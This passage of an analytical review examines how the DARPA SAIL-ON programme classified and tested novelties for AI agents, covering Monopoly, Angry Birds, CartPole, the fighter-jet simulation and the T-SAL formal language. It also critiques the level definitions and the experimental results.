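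Teams then graded novelties as easy, medium or hard. A complete test would need 72 kinds of novelty, one for each combination of the eight levels, three ways of being new and three difficulty grades.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one Monopoly-playing agent performed in SAIL-ON's evaluation. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents. An independent evaluator introduced a novelty in one of the games and kept it for the remaining games. The results use the abbreviations CN, AN and RN, which evidently stand for class, attribute and representation novelty.

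| Type of novelty | Detection accuracy (easy, medium, hard) | Games won (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Attribute | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Representation | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

Without novelty, the program won 76 per cent of its games. It lost more games with harder class novelties, as the grades suggest, although it detected them slightly more often. The pattern was reversed for representation novelties. The program won far more often than usual with medium attribute novelties, which apparently made the game easier. The best competing program's results also did not follow the grades, as it won 62 per cent of games with medium class novelties and 58 per cent with easy ones. These results come from one game, but they show that a grade can be a poor predictor of a novelty's difficulty for a particular agent.

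Participants did not agree on what the grades measure. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* relates them to both detection and accommodation, whereas Doctor and colleagues mention only accommodation. Teams also set the grades in different ways. Chadwick and colleagues report that some used a fixed value for each grade, such as missile ranges of 50, 55 and 60 km, while others drew values at random from a separate range for each grade. In the missile example, "hard" means further from normal, which is only a guess about difficulty. The same kind of guess was wrong about detection in the three-dimensional version of CartPole, where the agent took longest to notice the "easy" changes to the balls' actions.

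### Ambiguous levels

Molineaux and colleagues write that they keep the word "hierarchy" for historical reasons and that nobody should expect the categories to form one. They allow, however, that higher levels may require more sophisticated world models. Chadwick and colleagues grant that each level is in one sense more complex than the last, but deny that novelties necessarily become harder to detect, characterise or accommodate at higher levels.

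The Working Group intended the levels to be mutually exclusive, but Chadwick and colleagues found that some novelties fitted more than one level, and they assigned each to the level that fitted best. The distinctions in their lists are fine. A missile launcher that becomes mobile is an action novelty, but one that moves towards the jet is an interaction novelty. A broken sensor that sends the jet no data is a relation novelty, but one that sends false data is an interaction novelty. They class an enemy fighter's arrival in mid-mission as an event, although a new fighter looks very much like a new agent.

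They also count additional missile launchers as an agent novelty. The programme's guidance distinguishes object novelty from "instance" novelty, in which more objects of an existing type appear. Additional launchers of the same kind seem similar to instance novelty.

Some of the vagueness in the definitions was deliberate. The guidance separates agents from objects by whether they show goal-oriented behaviour. It allows for disagreement among researchers about what counts as such behaviour, and it lets random exploration count as a goal. One team could therefore class a cleaning robot that wanders at random as an agent, while another classes it as an object. According to Molineaux and colleagues, ambiguity in the definitions led groups to generate novelties by different standards.

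The guidance also would not have settled what "interactions" meant for the builders of the three-dimensional CartPole agent. Interactions can include the point-of-view agent under the guidance, so it does not rule out the builders' first reading, which included collisions between the balls and the cart.

Participants did not present the list as complete. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* distinguishes theories of novelty, which can describe anything conceivable, from ontologies, which classify what is realistic, and categories, which cover a practically important and scientifically useful subset. On this view, the levels are categories, and a tester can reasonably use them as a checklist. Overlaps matter more than gaps for that purpose, because two laboratories can still compare results if they omit the same kinds of novelty, but not if they assign the same change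 to different levels.

### A definition about agents and levels about the world

If novelty is defined in terms of an agent's model, whether a change is novel depends on the agent. The SAIL-ON levels instead sort changes by which part of the world has changed. A tester can therefore assign stronger gravity to level 6 without knowing anything about the agent, but cannot tell from this whether the change is novel under the definition. Suppose one CartPole agent's model fixes gravity at 9.8, while another agent makes a new estimate in every attempt. Stronger gravity violates an assumption of the first agent only.

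A situation can also be a novelty under the definition when nothing in the world has changed. If an engineer gives an agent the wrong value for gravity, the agent's first push already takes place in a situation that violates its assumptions, but the world is the same, so a tester has no change to assign to a level.

DARPA partly anticipated the gap. It required each generator team to start from a domain that already had an AI solution, and it named exposing the implicit assumptions of such solutions as one of the teams' main challenges. A novelty designed to break those assumptions would be novel for the existing solution, and probably for similar ones. But the evaluation used agents that other teams had built, which did not necessarily share those assumptions.

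The version of the definition that refers to a specified domain fits the levels much better, because the designer of a generator can work out the assumptions from the description of the domain, and all agents then face the same novelties. However, some of these novelties don't contradict anything the agent believed, as with the larger chessboard and the program that checks its size.

Molineaux and colleagues, who wrote formal tests for the levels, report that a novelty's category has sometimes changed with how people described the environment. In CartPole, for instance, a designer could describe a steady sideways force as wind, which belongs to level 6, or as the pull of a fixed magnet on the cart, which looks more like a relation between two entities. The researchers add that an agent that has learned its own description of the environment might categorise a novelty differently from a human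 observer, even if both descriptions fit the same observations.

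## The SAIL-ON levels turned into changes in games and simulations

To test an agent on a level such as "relations", researchers first have to turn the level into a specific change in a specific domain. The table shows how they did this in three domains. In Monopoly, four players move round a board, buying properties and charging each other rent until only one is solvent. In Angry Birds, the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The third domain is a fighter-jet mission that Chadwick and colleagues call Scenario Zero.

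| Level | Monopoly | Angry Birds | Scenario Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Extra dice, or a property in a new colour | Pigs or blocks in a new colour | A civilian town near the target, which the jet must not hit |
| 2. Agents | – | A fan that blows objects to the right | Missiles with a longer range |
| 3. Actions | Players may choose to stay in jail, for a fee whenever they collect rent | A column of rising air pushes objects up harder | A missile launcher becomes a decoy |
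| 4. Relations | A player who builds on one property of a colour must build on the others in the same move | The slingshot stands on the right instead of the left | A launcher stands on more difficult terrain |
| 5. Interactions | Players can lend each other money | Round wooden blocks repel each other and attract other objects | The launcher or the ammunition store becomes harder to destroy |
| 6. Rules, or environments | Planned: the UK board replaces the US one | Gravity pulls upwards | No-fire zones apply to everyone |
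| 7. Goals | – | The column of air pushes objects down instead of up | The launchers try to destroy the jet instead of defending the store |
| 8. Events | – | A storm starts when the first bird dies and pushes objects to the right | An enemy fighter arrives in mid-mission |

The Angry Birds examples come from *NovPhy*, which has one novelty for each level. The Monopoly examples of the dice, the colours and the UK board come from *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025), which describes the simulator but does not sort its novelties by the eight levels. The Monopoly examples for levels 3 to 5 come from *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which describes an agent built for the simulator. Neither Monopoly paper gives an example for the levels marked with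 a dash.

Level numbers also vary between sources. *NovPhy* puts interactions at level 4 and relations at level 5, while Thai and colleagues number actions, interactions and relations from 1 to 3.

### What the Monopoly simulator can change

Kejriwal and Thomas's Monopoly simulator, GNOME, keeps the programs that play the game separate from the software that alters it. The public version supports hundreds of novelties. For SAIL-ON's tests, the researchers used a private library of about 45 to 50 novelties so that other teams could not prepare for them. The researchers sorted these into class, attribute and representation novelties.

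Their simplest class novelty is adding dice. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties on the US Monopoly board, are two spaces apart and share a colour. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next. With three dice the lowest possible total is 3, so the chance is zero. Owning a whole colour therefore brings in less rent, while owning all four railroads still pays well, so an agent that adapts should change what it buys.

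Attribute novelties are common in Monopoly because each property has a price, a rent and a colour. One such novelty gives every property the same colour except for one group, which leaves two possible monopolies instead of eight. Kejriwal and Thomas tried this with Boardwalk and Park Place as the unchanged group. When different players owned the two properties, neither would sell, because each was trying to complete the pair. All the players kept collecting $200 per circuit of the board, and the game tended to go on forever. The simulator's own agents could not adapt to novelty, so they could not break the stalemate.

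For representation, the simulator can stretch a space on the board. If each of the two tax spaces covers five squares, a player may pay tax several times in one circuit. A stretched property is worth buying at a high price, because rivals land on it more often. The label "representation" is questionable here. Kejriwal and Thomas define a representation novelty as a change in how the game specifies things, and their example is turning the Angry Birds picture upside down, which does not change the physics. A longer tax space costs players money however well they understand the new board. Similarly, the upward gravity in *NovPhy* is not a representation novelty, because the objects do fall upwards.

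Some of the simulator's changes imitate economic policy. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2021), Kejriwal mentions a wealth tax and rent control.

### Two ways to repaint Boardwalk

In Monopoly, a player can build on a property only after getting every property of its colour. Suppose Boardwalk turns lime-green, a colour that no other property has. Boardwalk is now a group of its own, so whoever buys it can build on it immediately. The same is true of Park Place, which is now the only blue property. A good player would try to exploit this, and a player who still thinks of the two as a pair would waste money and time trying to get both.

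If both properties turn lime-green, they are still a pair, and every strategy that worked before still works. Kejriwal and Thomas note that an agent that cannot adapt could play on without trouble, provided its software does not crash on an unfamiliar colour.

Both changes are the same kind of attribute novelty, and the harmless one alters more of the board. A novelty's category and the number of things it changes are therefore poor guides to its importance. Colour matters here because it determines which properties form a group, and only the first change breaks one up.

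The two changes also show that an agent can exploit a novelty without detecting it. A program that works out the colour groups in every game would automatically start building on a lone Boardwalk, whereas a program with a fixed list of pairs would not.

### Changes that fit more than one level

The repainted Boardwalk is hard to assign to a level because colour defines a group in Monopoly. Colour is an attribute of an object, which suggests level 1, but the important effect of the change is that Boardwalk no longer belongs with Park Place. That is a relationship between two objects, which suggests level 4. A pink pig in Angry Birds is not ambiguous in this way, since nothing else depends on its colour.

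Kejriwal and Thomas treat a third die as a class novelty, although it seems closer to an "instance" novelty because a die is a familiar kind of object. They are unsure whether a biased die belongs to an unseen class, but think the distinction is unimportant in practice.

*Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) describes a new dice rule under which players no longer get an extra turn for rolling doubles, and assesses such changes by how much they alter a baseline agent's wins. The rule applies to every player, so it fits level 6 under the name "rules". But Thai and colleagues define an action novelty as a change in the available actions, their preconditions or their effects, so the new rule is an action novelty if rolling the dice is an action. Their definition also covers changes to the agent's own abilities, such as choosing to stay in jail, which the programme's guidance did not clearly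 assign to any level.

In the military examples, some kinds of change moved to a different level within about a year. *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2024) adopts the mapping of Chadwick and colleagues, shares several authors with that earlier paper, and keeps mobile launchers under actions. However, it classes an unexpectedly hardened target as a relation novelty, whereas the earlier paper puts greater survivability under interactions. It also moves no-fire zones from rules to relations. Anyone comparing the two papers' results by level would first have to undo these changes.

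Even in *NovPhy*, which has one novelty per level, some novelties are hard to classify. The fan and the storm both push objects to the right, but *NovPhy* classes the fan as a new agent and the storm as an event. It treats the column of rising air as an agent with a goal, so pushing harder counts as a change in its actions, while pushing down counts as a change in its goal. A programmer could make either change by altering a single number that sets the size and direction of the force.

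### Eight novelties in five physical scenarios

*NovPhy* combines each of its eight novelties with five kinds of physical problem, so that no novelty is tested in only one situation. The player has to destroy the target with a single force or several forces, or by making an object roll, fall or slide onto it. This gives 40 combinations, and the researchers generated 350 tasks for each.

They designed every task so that the player has to work with the novelty to succeed. For example, a task with upward gravity may require rolling an object up a ramp. Each combination also has a set of normal tasks that require a different solution, so an agent cannot pass the novel tasks by repeating what it did before. The researchers acknowledge that this makes detection trivial, because an agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working.

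The researchers tested 11 agents: three with hand-written strategies, seven that learn or search for new solutions, and one that shoots at random. In each trial, an agent faced between 1 and 40 normal tasks and then 40 novel ones. The researchers told the seven learning agents when the novelty began. They also recruited 47 people with little or no experience of the game, who played up to four normal tasks and then four novel ones in each trial.

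The table shows how many of the later novel tasks the players passed. These were the last two of four tasks for people and the last 20 of 40 for agents. Both agents use the same kind of neural network, trained by trial and error on the normal tasks. One has a component for adapting to novelty, and the other stops learning after training.

| Level | People | Network that adapts | Network that stops learning |
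|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95% | 79% | 65% |
| Agents | 85% | 73% | 6% |
| Actions | 78% | 56% | 7% |
| Relations | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Interactions | 69% | 75% | 10% |
| Environments | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| Goals | 78% | 45% | 7% |
| Events | 76% | 21% | 27% |

The most striking results are for relations and environments. People passed 97 per cent of the tasks with the slingshot on the right and 92 per cent of those with upward gravity, while the adapting network failed almost all of them. The researchers attribute this to the network's trajectory planner, a supplied program that calculates how to release a bird to hit a chosen target. The planner assumes the normal arrangement and normal gravity, and the network could not alter it. The agent that chose its release points at random passed 3 per cent of the tasks with upward gravity, more than the adapting network did.

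People did worst on tasks that needed a very accurate shot, such as those with the magnetic blocks. The adapting network did slightly better than people on that level, but it had ten times as many novel tasks to learn from and had not caught up with people within the first four tasks.

People reported the novelty correctly in 96 per cent of trials, usually in the first task where it appeared. They took longest to detect stronger air, magnetic blocks and reversed air, because none of these is visible until an object moves. Ease of detection therefore depended more on visibility than on level. In one combination, where stronger air required only a slightly different shot angle, people adapted equally well whether or not they had noticed the change.

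### Level and difficulty

Langley hypothesised that changes to interactions and capabilities are harder to handle than changes to object classes and attributes, and noted that testing this would first require specific performance tasks. *NovPhy* provides such tasks for part of the hypothesis, with the new colour as a change of attribute and the magnetic blocks as a change of interaction. People passed 95 per cent of the colour tasks and 69 per cent of the magnetic tasks, and the network that stopped learning passed 65 and 10 per cent. Both results agree with the hypothesis. The adapting network passed 79 and 75 per cent, a gap well within the reported margins of error.

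This is weak support, because *NovPhy* has only one novelty for each level. The researchers attribute the agents' good results on the object novelty to the one they chose, a new colour, which hardly affects what the agent should do. A heavier or more slippery block would also have been an object novelty and might have been much harder. The part of the hypothesis about capabilities is harder still to check, because none of the eight novelties gives the player a new ability or takes one away.

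People's average pass rate is almost the same across the three groups of levels, at 86 per cent for single entities, 83 for multiple entities and 82 for complex phenomena. The adapting network's average falls from 69 to 38 to 22 per cent, which looks like the order that DARPA expected. But much of the decline comes from the trajectory planner, and an agent with a different planner could produce a different order.

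The storm and the fan push objects in the same direction, but the adapting network passed 73 per cent of the tasks with the fan and 21 per cent of those with the storm. The storm starts only after the first bird has died, so the player has to waste one bird and then use the second. This extra step probably made the storm harder, and a designer could have added a similar step to a novelty at any level.

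The Monopoly results do not settle the question either. The team that created the simulator tested the agent of Thai and colleagues on more than 60 novelties in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent detected the novelty in every trial with new actions and interactions, but in only 80 per cent of trials with hard relation novelties, some of which appear only if the agent does a particular thing. For example, the agent can discover a new rule for building on the green properties only by owning all of them. They are among the hardest to collect, and in some tournaments the agent never owned them all.

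The level of novelty had no clear effect on how well the agent played. The evaluators scored the agent by dividing its win rate by a baseline of 65 per cent. After the novelty, its average scores ranged from 113 to 152 per cent across the levels and grades. Before it, when every game was ordinary Monopoly, they already ranged from 122 to 150 per cent, so most of the variation between levels could be chance.

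Thai and colleagues also ran their agent with its novelty handling switched off. Its win rate fell from 83 to 76 per cent in games with action novelties, from 90 to 73 per cent with interaction novelties and from 82 to 68 per cent with relation novelties. Novelty handling therefore helped most with interactions, but the win rates varied by 5 to 9 percentage points from run to run, so the differences between levels are uncertain.

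The military tests suggest that the simulator can affect performance more than the novelty level does. Chao and colleagues tested HYDRA, a planning system that revises its model of the world when events do not match its predictions, in a medium-fidelity simulator and in a more realistic one with more noise and chance. After the enemy's missiles gained range, HYDRA destroyed the target in every battle in the first simulator but in only 9 per cent of battles in the second. In the realistic simulator, it did much better against severe weather, a novelty four levels higher, destroying the target in 71 per cent of battles. Chao and colleagues caution that they had not fully adapted HYDRA's model to that simulator, where it missed some targets even before the novelty was introduced.

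This fits *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, which distinguishes a domain's complexity from a novelty's difficulty but predicts that complexity affects difficulty.

Raw success rates can also mislead, because the right response differs between novelties. When the novelty was a no-fire entity close to the target, HYDRA destroyed the target in only 5 per cent of battles, which was a good result because the correct response was to abort the mission.

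HYDRA also responded in the same way to novelties at three levels. In the medium-fidelity simulator, Chao and colleagues introduced longer-range missiles (agents), an enemy aircraft with a different patrol area (goals) and an advanced enemy aircraft (events). Each time, HYDRA lost aircraft while the target survived, and it revised its model by extending the range of the enemy's missiles by one grid cell. This revision was wrong for the second and third novelties, but it made the jets take a wider route, which also kept them away from the enemy aircraft. The success rate was the same for all three novelties, so a change of goal was no harder for HYDRA than a change of range. Its observations did not distinguish the two, and the same detour solved both.

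Other researchers have looked for predictors of difficulty that do not depend on levels. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) proposes a measure for object novelties only, which assumes that novelties within level 1 can differ in how hard they are to detect. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (2022), by Nikonova, Xue and colleagues, predicted the difficulty of 12 novelties in Angry Birds from how much each one changed the set of successful shots. Agents designed to cope with novelty passed 22 per cent of the games with novelties predicted to be hard, and 39 per cent of those in each of the medium and easy groups. The method identified the hardest group but barely separated the other two.

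## Novelty as a change of environment: Langley's proposal and the T-SAL language

The SAIL-ON levels have only verbal definitions, so testers can disagree about whether the Angry Birds fan is an agent or part of the weather. A formal description of the environment would give them something more definite to classify. Langley suggested in 2020 that a theory of novelty should start from such a description and treat each novelty as an operation that changes it. Molineaux and colleagues later designed a language for this purpose, T-SAL (Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language), and used it to write a formal test for each of the eight levels.

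### Langley's four parts of an environment

Langley's main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle designed to work near the surface in coastal waters. It enters a region with unfamiliar rock formations, kelp that can foul its propellers, predators that may attack it, and currents that push it off course. Near a volcanic vent, it encounters upward currents and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries.

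Langley divides an environment into four parts, each with its own kind of transformation. The table applies them to the vehicle.

| Part | What it includes | Possible transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Space-time setting | The extent of the space, and attributes that vary over it, such as salinity or the speed of the water | The currents reverse |
| Structures | Objects and their categories, and the contents of agents' memories | A new species of kelp appears |
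| Processes | Physical mechanisms, the effects of agents' actions, and the ways in which objects give rise to perceptions | A new reaction drains the batteries, or the sonar develops a blind spot |
| Constraints | Natural laws, and the goals and social norms of other agents | A reaction that needed hot water now also occurs in cold water |

This description is separate from the vehicle's own world model, which may use a different notation. The description includes the behaviour of other agents, so a change in a predator's hunting habits counts as a change in the environment.

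The example fits the scheme less neatly than it appears to in the table, because the vehicle moves and the vent was there all along. If the environment is the whole ocean, nothing has changed, so there is no transformation. To count the vent as a novelty, a designer has to treat the coastal waters and the deeper region as two environments, with the second as a transformed version of the first. That choice is reasonable, but it depends on where the vehicle has worked before.

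Langley matches the parts to DARPA's original nine varieties of novelty. Object classes and attributes are physical structures, representations are mental structures, interactions are physical processes, and capabilities are control processes (the effects of agents' actions). The environment is the spatial setting, relations are physical constraints, and goals and context are constraints on agents. Capabilities have a clear place in this scheme but not in the later eight levels. Perceptual processes, such as the workings of the sonar, match none of the nine.

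Transformations also have a use in learning, which Langley regards as a search through possible models. The search needs operators that turn one model into another, so a tester could use an operator such as "add a process" to create a novelty, and an agent could use it to revise its model afterwards. The scheme also suggests hypotheses about difficulty. For example, Langley expects global changes, such as a different viscosity throughout the ocean, to harm performance more than local ones, but expects agents to recover faster from global changes because these generate more data.

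He deliberately proposed no formalism, although he wrote that a full theory would need one for stating the transformations.

### Describing an environment in a planning language

Molineaux and colleagues built T-SAL on PDDL, the planning domain definition language, which researchers have used since 1998 to describe problems for planning programs. A PDDL description has two parts. The "domain" lists the types of object, their properties and the available actions, along with each action's preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and its effects, the changes it makes. The "problem" lists the particular objects present, their starting state and the goal. A planner then searches for a series of actions that leads to the goal.

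A T-SAL domain works in much the same way. The paper's examples come from a version of CartPole with moving blocks and room for several carts. Its push action requires the agent to control the cart, and its effect is to increase the cart's velocity. T-SAL also has events, which happen without anyone choosing them, and processes, which produce continuous change such as the turning of the pole. Both come from PDDL+, an extension of PDDL. T-SAL adds events that occur at random and effects that create new objects, so the number of objects has no upper limit.

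T-SAL replaces the single problem with a scenario generator, which draws the objects and their starting values from random distributions. The generator also includes a calculation that scores each agent's performance. In one example, the score is minus the sum of the squared angles of the poles that the agent controls, so an agent scores best when its poles are upright. An environment is a pair (*d*, *sg*) of a domain and a scenario generator.

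### R-transformations and T-transformations

An R-transformation changes the domain, and therefore the dynamics of the environment. Molineaux and colleagues define 30 of them. Ten change the set of possible states, for example by adding a type or a property. Six change what agents can do, eight change events, and six change processes.

A T-transformation changes the scenario generator, and therefore the starting situations or the score. There are six, although the paper's text gives the number as five. The letters R and T come from Wiggins's Creative Systems Framework, a formal theory of creativity in which R is a set of rules that constrain a universe and T is a set of rules for moving through it.

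Realistic novelties often need both R-transformations and T-transformations. For example, to give agents a limited budget for pushing, a designer uses R-transformations to add a push budget property, a precondition that the budget must exceed the force of the push, and an effect that subtracts the force from the budget. A T-transformation then gives each agent a starting budget of 100.

The definition puts no limit on how different the second environment may be. The operations can add or remove any element of a domain, so a long enough sequence of them would turn CartPole into chess, provided that T-SAL can describe both.

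### A difference without a date

Molineaux and colleagues define a novelty as a difference between two environments, so a novelty does not occur at a point in time. CartPole with a gravity of 11 differs from CartPole with a gravity of 9.8 even if nobody runs the modified version.

A tester who compares two complete descriptions of the environment sees the whole difference at once, and that difference does not disappear over time. This avoids the difficulties that gradual and lasting changes cause for the unified framework's experience tensor.

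However, the definition doesn't cover how or when a change arrives. When Senator's chess program meets a new rule in mid-game, the game switches from one environment to another under this definition, but neither environment's description includes the switch. A designer could instead write the change into the rules, as in one of the paper's examples, where an event tilts the poles by 5 degrees every 20 units of time. Once the domain contains that event, every tilt it causes belongs to the same environment and is not a novelty, however much it surprises the agent.

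*Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* describes the field's task as coping with "structurally unexpected environmental changes". This places the change in the environment, as T-SAL does, but the word "unexpected" reintroduces somebody's expectations.

### The test for objects

A sequence of transformations can pass the test for object novelty in three ways. It can add a type of object, or reclassify one, so that an existing property now applies to it. It can add a property that objects have. Or it can replace the generator that sets the starting values of such a property. The property must also be relevant, which means that some precondition, trigger, process condition or performance calculation refers to it, directly or through a definition. Leaving out the first way, the test for a sequence *t* is:

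object(*t*) ⇔ some step of *t* adds *f* or replaces the generator of *f*, where *f* applies to an object and relevant(*f*)

The paper's example doubles the starting velocity of the blocks by replacing the generator of that object property. The original generator gives each block a velocity of 1 or −1, and the new one gives it 2 or −2.

The property is less clearly relevant. None of the conditions or calculations that the paper prints for CartPole refers to a block's velocity. A fuller description would presumably include a process that moves the blocks, but velocity would appear there in the calculation of how far they move, which the relevance clause does not cover. The example therefore fails the test unless some other rule depends on velocity, such as an event that ends the game when a fast block hits the cart. Extending the clause to cover calculations inside processes would probably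 solve the problem.

The relevance clause also affects how existing tests are classified. The object novelty in *NovPhy* is a new colour for pigs or blocks. If no rule of the game refers to colour, this is not an object novelty under T-SAL, even though it changes an attribute of an object.

In the formal version, as in the programme's guidance, extra blocks of an existing type are not an object novelty, because the test has no clause for a change in the number of objects. The formal version also distinguishes agents from objects by whether they can perform actions, so researchers no longer have to judge whether a wandering cleaning robot has a goal, as they did under the guidance. They still have to decide whether to describe its wandering as an action or a process, so some of the old disagreement may return.

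### The test for relations

A relation novelty involves a static property of two or more entities, which can be objects or agents. "Static" means that no action, event or process changes the property during play. In simplified form:

relation(*t*) ⇔ some step of *t* adds *f*, replaces the generator of *f*, or adds *f* to a condition or removes it from one, where *f* applies to at least two entities, static(*f*) and relevant(*f*)

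In the paper's example, each block must stay a minimum distance from each cart. The designer adds a property that gives this distance for every block-cart pair, draws each value at random between 0 and 1, and adds a precondition to the push action to enforce it.

The precondition's inequality is reversed, so an agent may push only if the cart will end up closer than the minimum distance to every block. In the paper's sample state, with blocks at −5, 5 and 10, no push could meet this condition. The error does not affect the classification, because the test depends on which properties appear in a condition, not on what the condition requires.

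The example passes the relation test, since the minimum distance applies to two entities, never changes during play, and appears in a precondition. But it also passes the object test, because the designer has added a property of blocks, which are objects, and the property is relevant because the push action depends on it. The new generator for the distances would also be enough to pass the object test.

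The formula for the object test is not restricted to new types of object, and the example of the doubled velocities uses the ordinary blocks. The verbal description could suggest a narrower test, since it mentions adding a type and then a property of "that object type".

A relation applies to at least two entities, each an object or an agent. Any relation novelty that adds a relevant property, or replaces the generator of one, therefore also passes the object test or the agent test (the same test applied to agents). Only a change that uses an existing relation in a new condition, or removes it from an old one, can be a relation novelty alone. The formal levels are therefore not mutually exclusive, although the Working Group intended them to be. Because each test is applied separately, a tester would need a further rule to give each novelty a single level, such as assigning it to the highest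 level whose test it passes.

The symbolic version of the relation test is also looser than its verbal description. It omits the relevance requirement, and it joins the three parts of "static" with "or" where the description requires "and". A property that actions change therefore counts as static as long as no event changes it. The paper's example of an interaction novelty, a new action that lets an agent switch to a nearby cart, also passes the symbolic relation test, because its preconditions refer to which agent controls which cart, and no event or process changes that.

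### The test for goals

The goal test is by far the shortest:

goal(*t*) ⇔ some step of *t* replaces the performance calculation

In the paper's example, the designer adds a clock and makes the score equal to the time elapsed. An agent now does best by lasting as long as possible without winning or losing.

Informally, level 7 concerns the goals of other agents, although the programme's guidance makes an exception for new goals that a teammate communicates to the agent under test. The formal test does not specify whose goal must change. T-SAL has a single performance calculation for all agents, so the clock replaces the score for every agent, including the one under test. If CartPole has only one agent, only that agent's goal changes. Under the rule Chadwick and colleagues follow, such a change defeats the purpose of the experiment.

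T-SAL seems able to express the narrower idea. A performance calculation can include a conditional, so a designer could write one that gives a named rival a new score and leaves the other scores unchanged. A stricter test could require the new calculation to keep the point-of-view agent's score the same in every state and change some other agent's score in at least one state.

Even then, a new score would not change how the rival behaves, because T-SAL describes which actions an agent can take and how well it has done, but not how it chooses. A simulator would have to supply a rival that plays for the new score. For the same reason, T-SAL cannot describe a poker opponent who starts to bluff more often while still trying to win money. Langley's scheme covers such an opponent because it counts other agents' behaviour as part of the environment.

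The action test has a related problem. It requires that the changed action not belong to an agent of the same type as the point-of-view agent, yet one of the paper's two examples of action novelty is the push budget, which applies to every agent.

### Classifying the route or the difference

The goal test also counts some changes that have no effect. If a designer replaces the performance calculation with an identical copy, the sequence still contains the required step and counts as a goal novelty. The object test can treat two ways of making the same change differently. A designer can set a block's starting velocity to 2 by replacing the generator or by fixing the value directly, but the test has a clause only for the generator.

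These cases arise because Molineaux and colleagues define novelty as a difference between two environments, but they test the sequence of steps that leads from one to the other. Many sequences can connect the same two environments, so one difference can fall into several categories.

Molineaux and Dannenhauer had proposed another approach in 2021. As Molineaux and colleagues describe it, that framework represents environments as partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state, and classifies the difference between the original and modified environments along a set of "dimensions". Because it compares only these two environments, it leaves much less freedom to describe the same change in different ways. But its classifications are harder to verify and do not match categories that people find intuitive, such as the SAIL-ON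 levels.

The dimensions are better for reporting results by category, because the categories should not depend on how the designer made the change. Recreating another laboratory's novelty requires the exact steps, which a T-SAL sequence will provide once the language has a complete specification of how to simulate a domain. The 2023 paper does not include that specification.

### Novelties that nobody designed

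Formal transformations also allow a program to generate novelties. In *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues describe one that applies 24 transformations to PDDL+ domains. They argue that novelties designed by people are biased, so an agent that copes with them may not cope with unknown unknowns. They define a novelty as a triple (*σ*, *σ*′, *α*) of an original environment, a modified one, and an agent for whom the two produce different experiences. The definition depends on the agent's senses and possible actions but not on its knowledge or strategy, so a change that cannot affect anything the agent could observe is not a novelty for it.

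The number of possible changes is large. For a domain about data networks from a 2018 planning competition, Dannenhauer and colleagues estimate that a single transformation can produce at least 1,570,323 different domains. Many would make poor tests, so they want the program to keep only "learnable" changes, which meet three conditions:

- **Relevant:** some strategy has a different expected performance in the two environments.
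- **Noticeable:** some strategy almost always leads to observations in the new environment that it almost never leads to in the old one.
- **Controllable:** in the new environment, some strategy does better than the one that was best in the old environment.

The conditions separate the familiar changes to CartPole fairly well. Somewhat stronger gravity is probably relevant, because a poor strategy such as always pushing left might drop the pole a little sooner. But the change is not controllable if the old best strategy still keeps the pole up for the whole attempt, since no other strategy can do better. A moderate sideways force is controllable, because an agent that allows for it does better. A sideways force stronger than the agent's push is not controllable if the pole falls whatever the agent does. Controllability closely resembles regret in the unified framework, since both concern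 how much an agent could gain by abandoning its old strategy.

The printed formula for controllability has "at least as well" where the text has "better". Every change would satisfy the formula, because the old strategy does at least as well as itself. Dannenhauer and colleagues also call unlearnable changes uninteresting on the grounds that such changes don't affect agents, which contradicts their own example of an unobservable event that immediately destroys the agent.

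They tested 136 novelties in the data-network domain, each of which added one new effect to an existing action or event. For each novelty, they set up ten problems in which the altered action or event was possible from the start. A planning program made one plan with the modified description and another with the original, and they ran both plans in the modified environment. A novelty counted as relevant if the two plans' costs differed on any problem. They then repeated the comparison on the competition's own problems and found that every novelty had some effect. Most effects were small, many novelties made the problems easier, and only a few made them slightly harder.

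In this experiment, they ran two strategies in the modified environment, one of which took the change into account. Measuring relevance as they define it would mean running one strategy in both environments. The experiment is closer to a test of controllability, which they say they left for future work. The planner also received the modified description, so the results do not show that an agent could learn the changes from experience.

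### The incompleteness objection

Boult and colleagues argue that any theory based on generating novelties, such as Langley's, must be incomplete, because a set of defined worlds plus any enumerable set of transformations between them is itself a closed world. A designer who lists 30 operations on types, actions and events has fixed in advance what kinds of change can happen. Boult and colleagues grant that such a model can be consistent with their framework.

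Dannenhauer and colleagues offer a partial answer. They write that novelty can come from sampling a space "too large to fully enumerate", and that nobody could realistically list every change. This is a good practical reason to expect a random generator to surprise an agent's developers. But a very large world can still be closed, as chess is, even though it has far more positions than anyone could list.

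A better reply is that the objection would make every simulated world closed, including the CartPole simulator that Boult and colleagues used, because the programs a computer can run also form an enumerable set. Their unified framework has a similar limit, since it cannot represent a change in anything that the researcher's list of numbers leaves out. T-SAL is more flexible here because one of its operations adds a new property to the description. The unified framework, however, can classify a state that no procedure generated, as long as the state fits the list.

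Langley would probably not regard a limited set of transformations as a defect. In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, he rejects as unrealistic the idea that open-world learning must be entirely unconstrained. An agent has to adapt quickly from little experience, and it needs fewer examples when its learning method allows fewer possible models. He recommends limiting the general form of a model, not its content. For example, an agent might assume that the world consists of kinds of object, places, skills and natural processes, without assuming which ones exist.

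This defence is reasonable for learning but less so for testing. If developers know that every novelty in a test will be a T-SAL transformation, they can build an agent that searches through T-SAL transformations for the one that explains its observations. The particular novelty would still be new to the agent, but its general form would be a known unknown. A high score would be good evidence that the agent can cope with changes that T-SAL can express, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with other changes.

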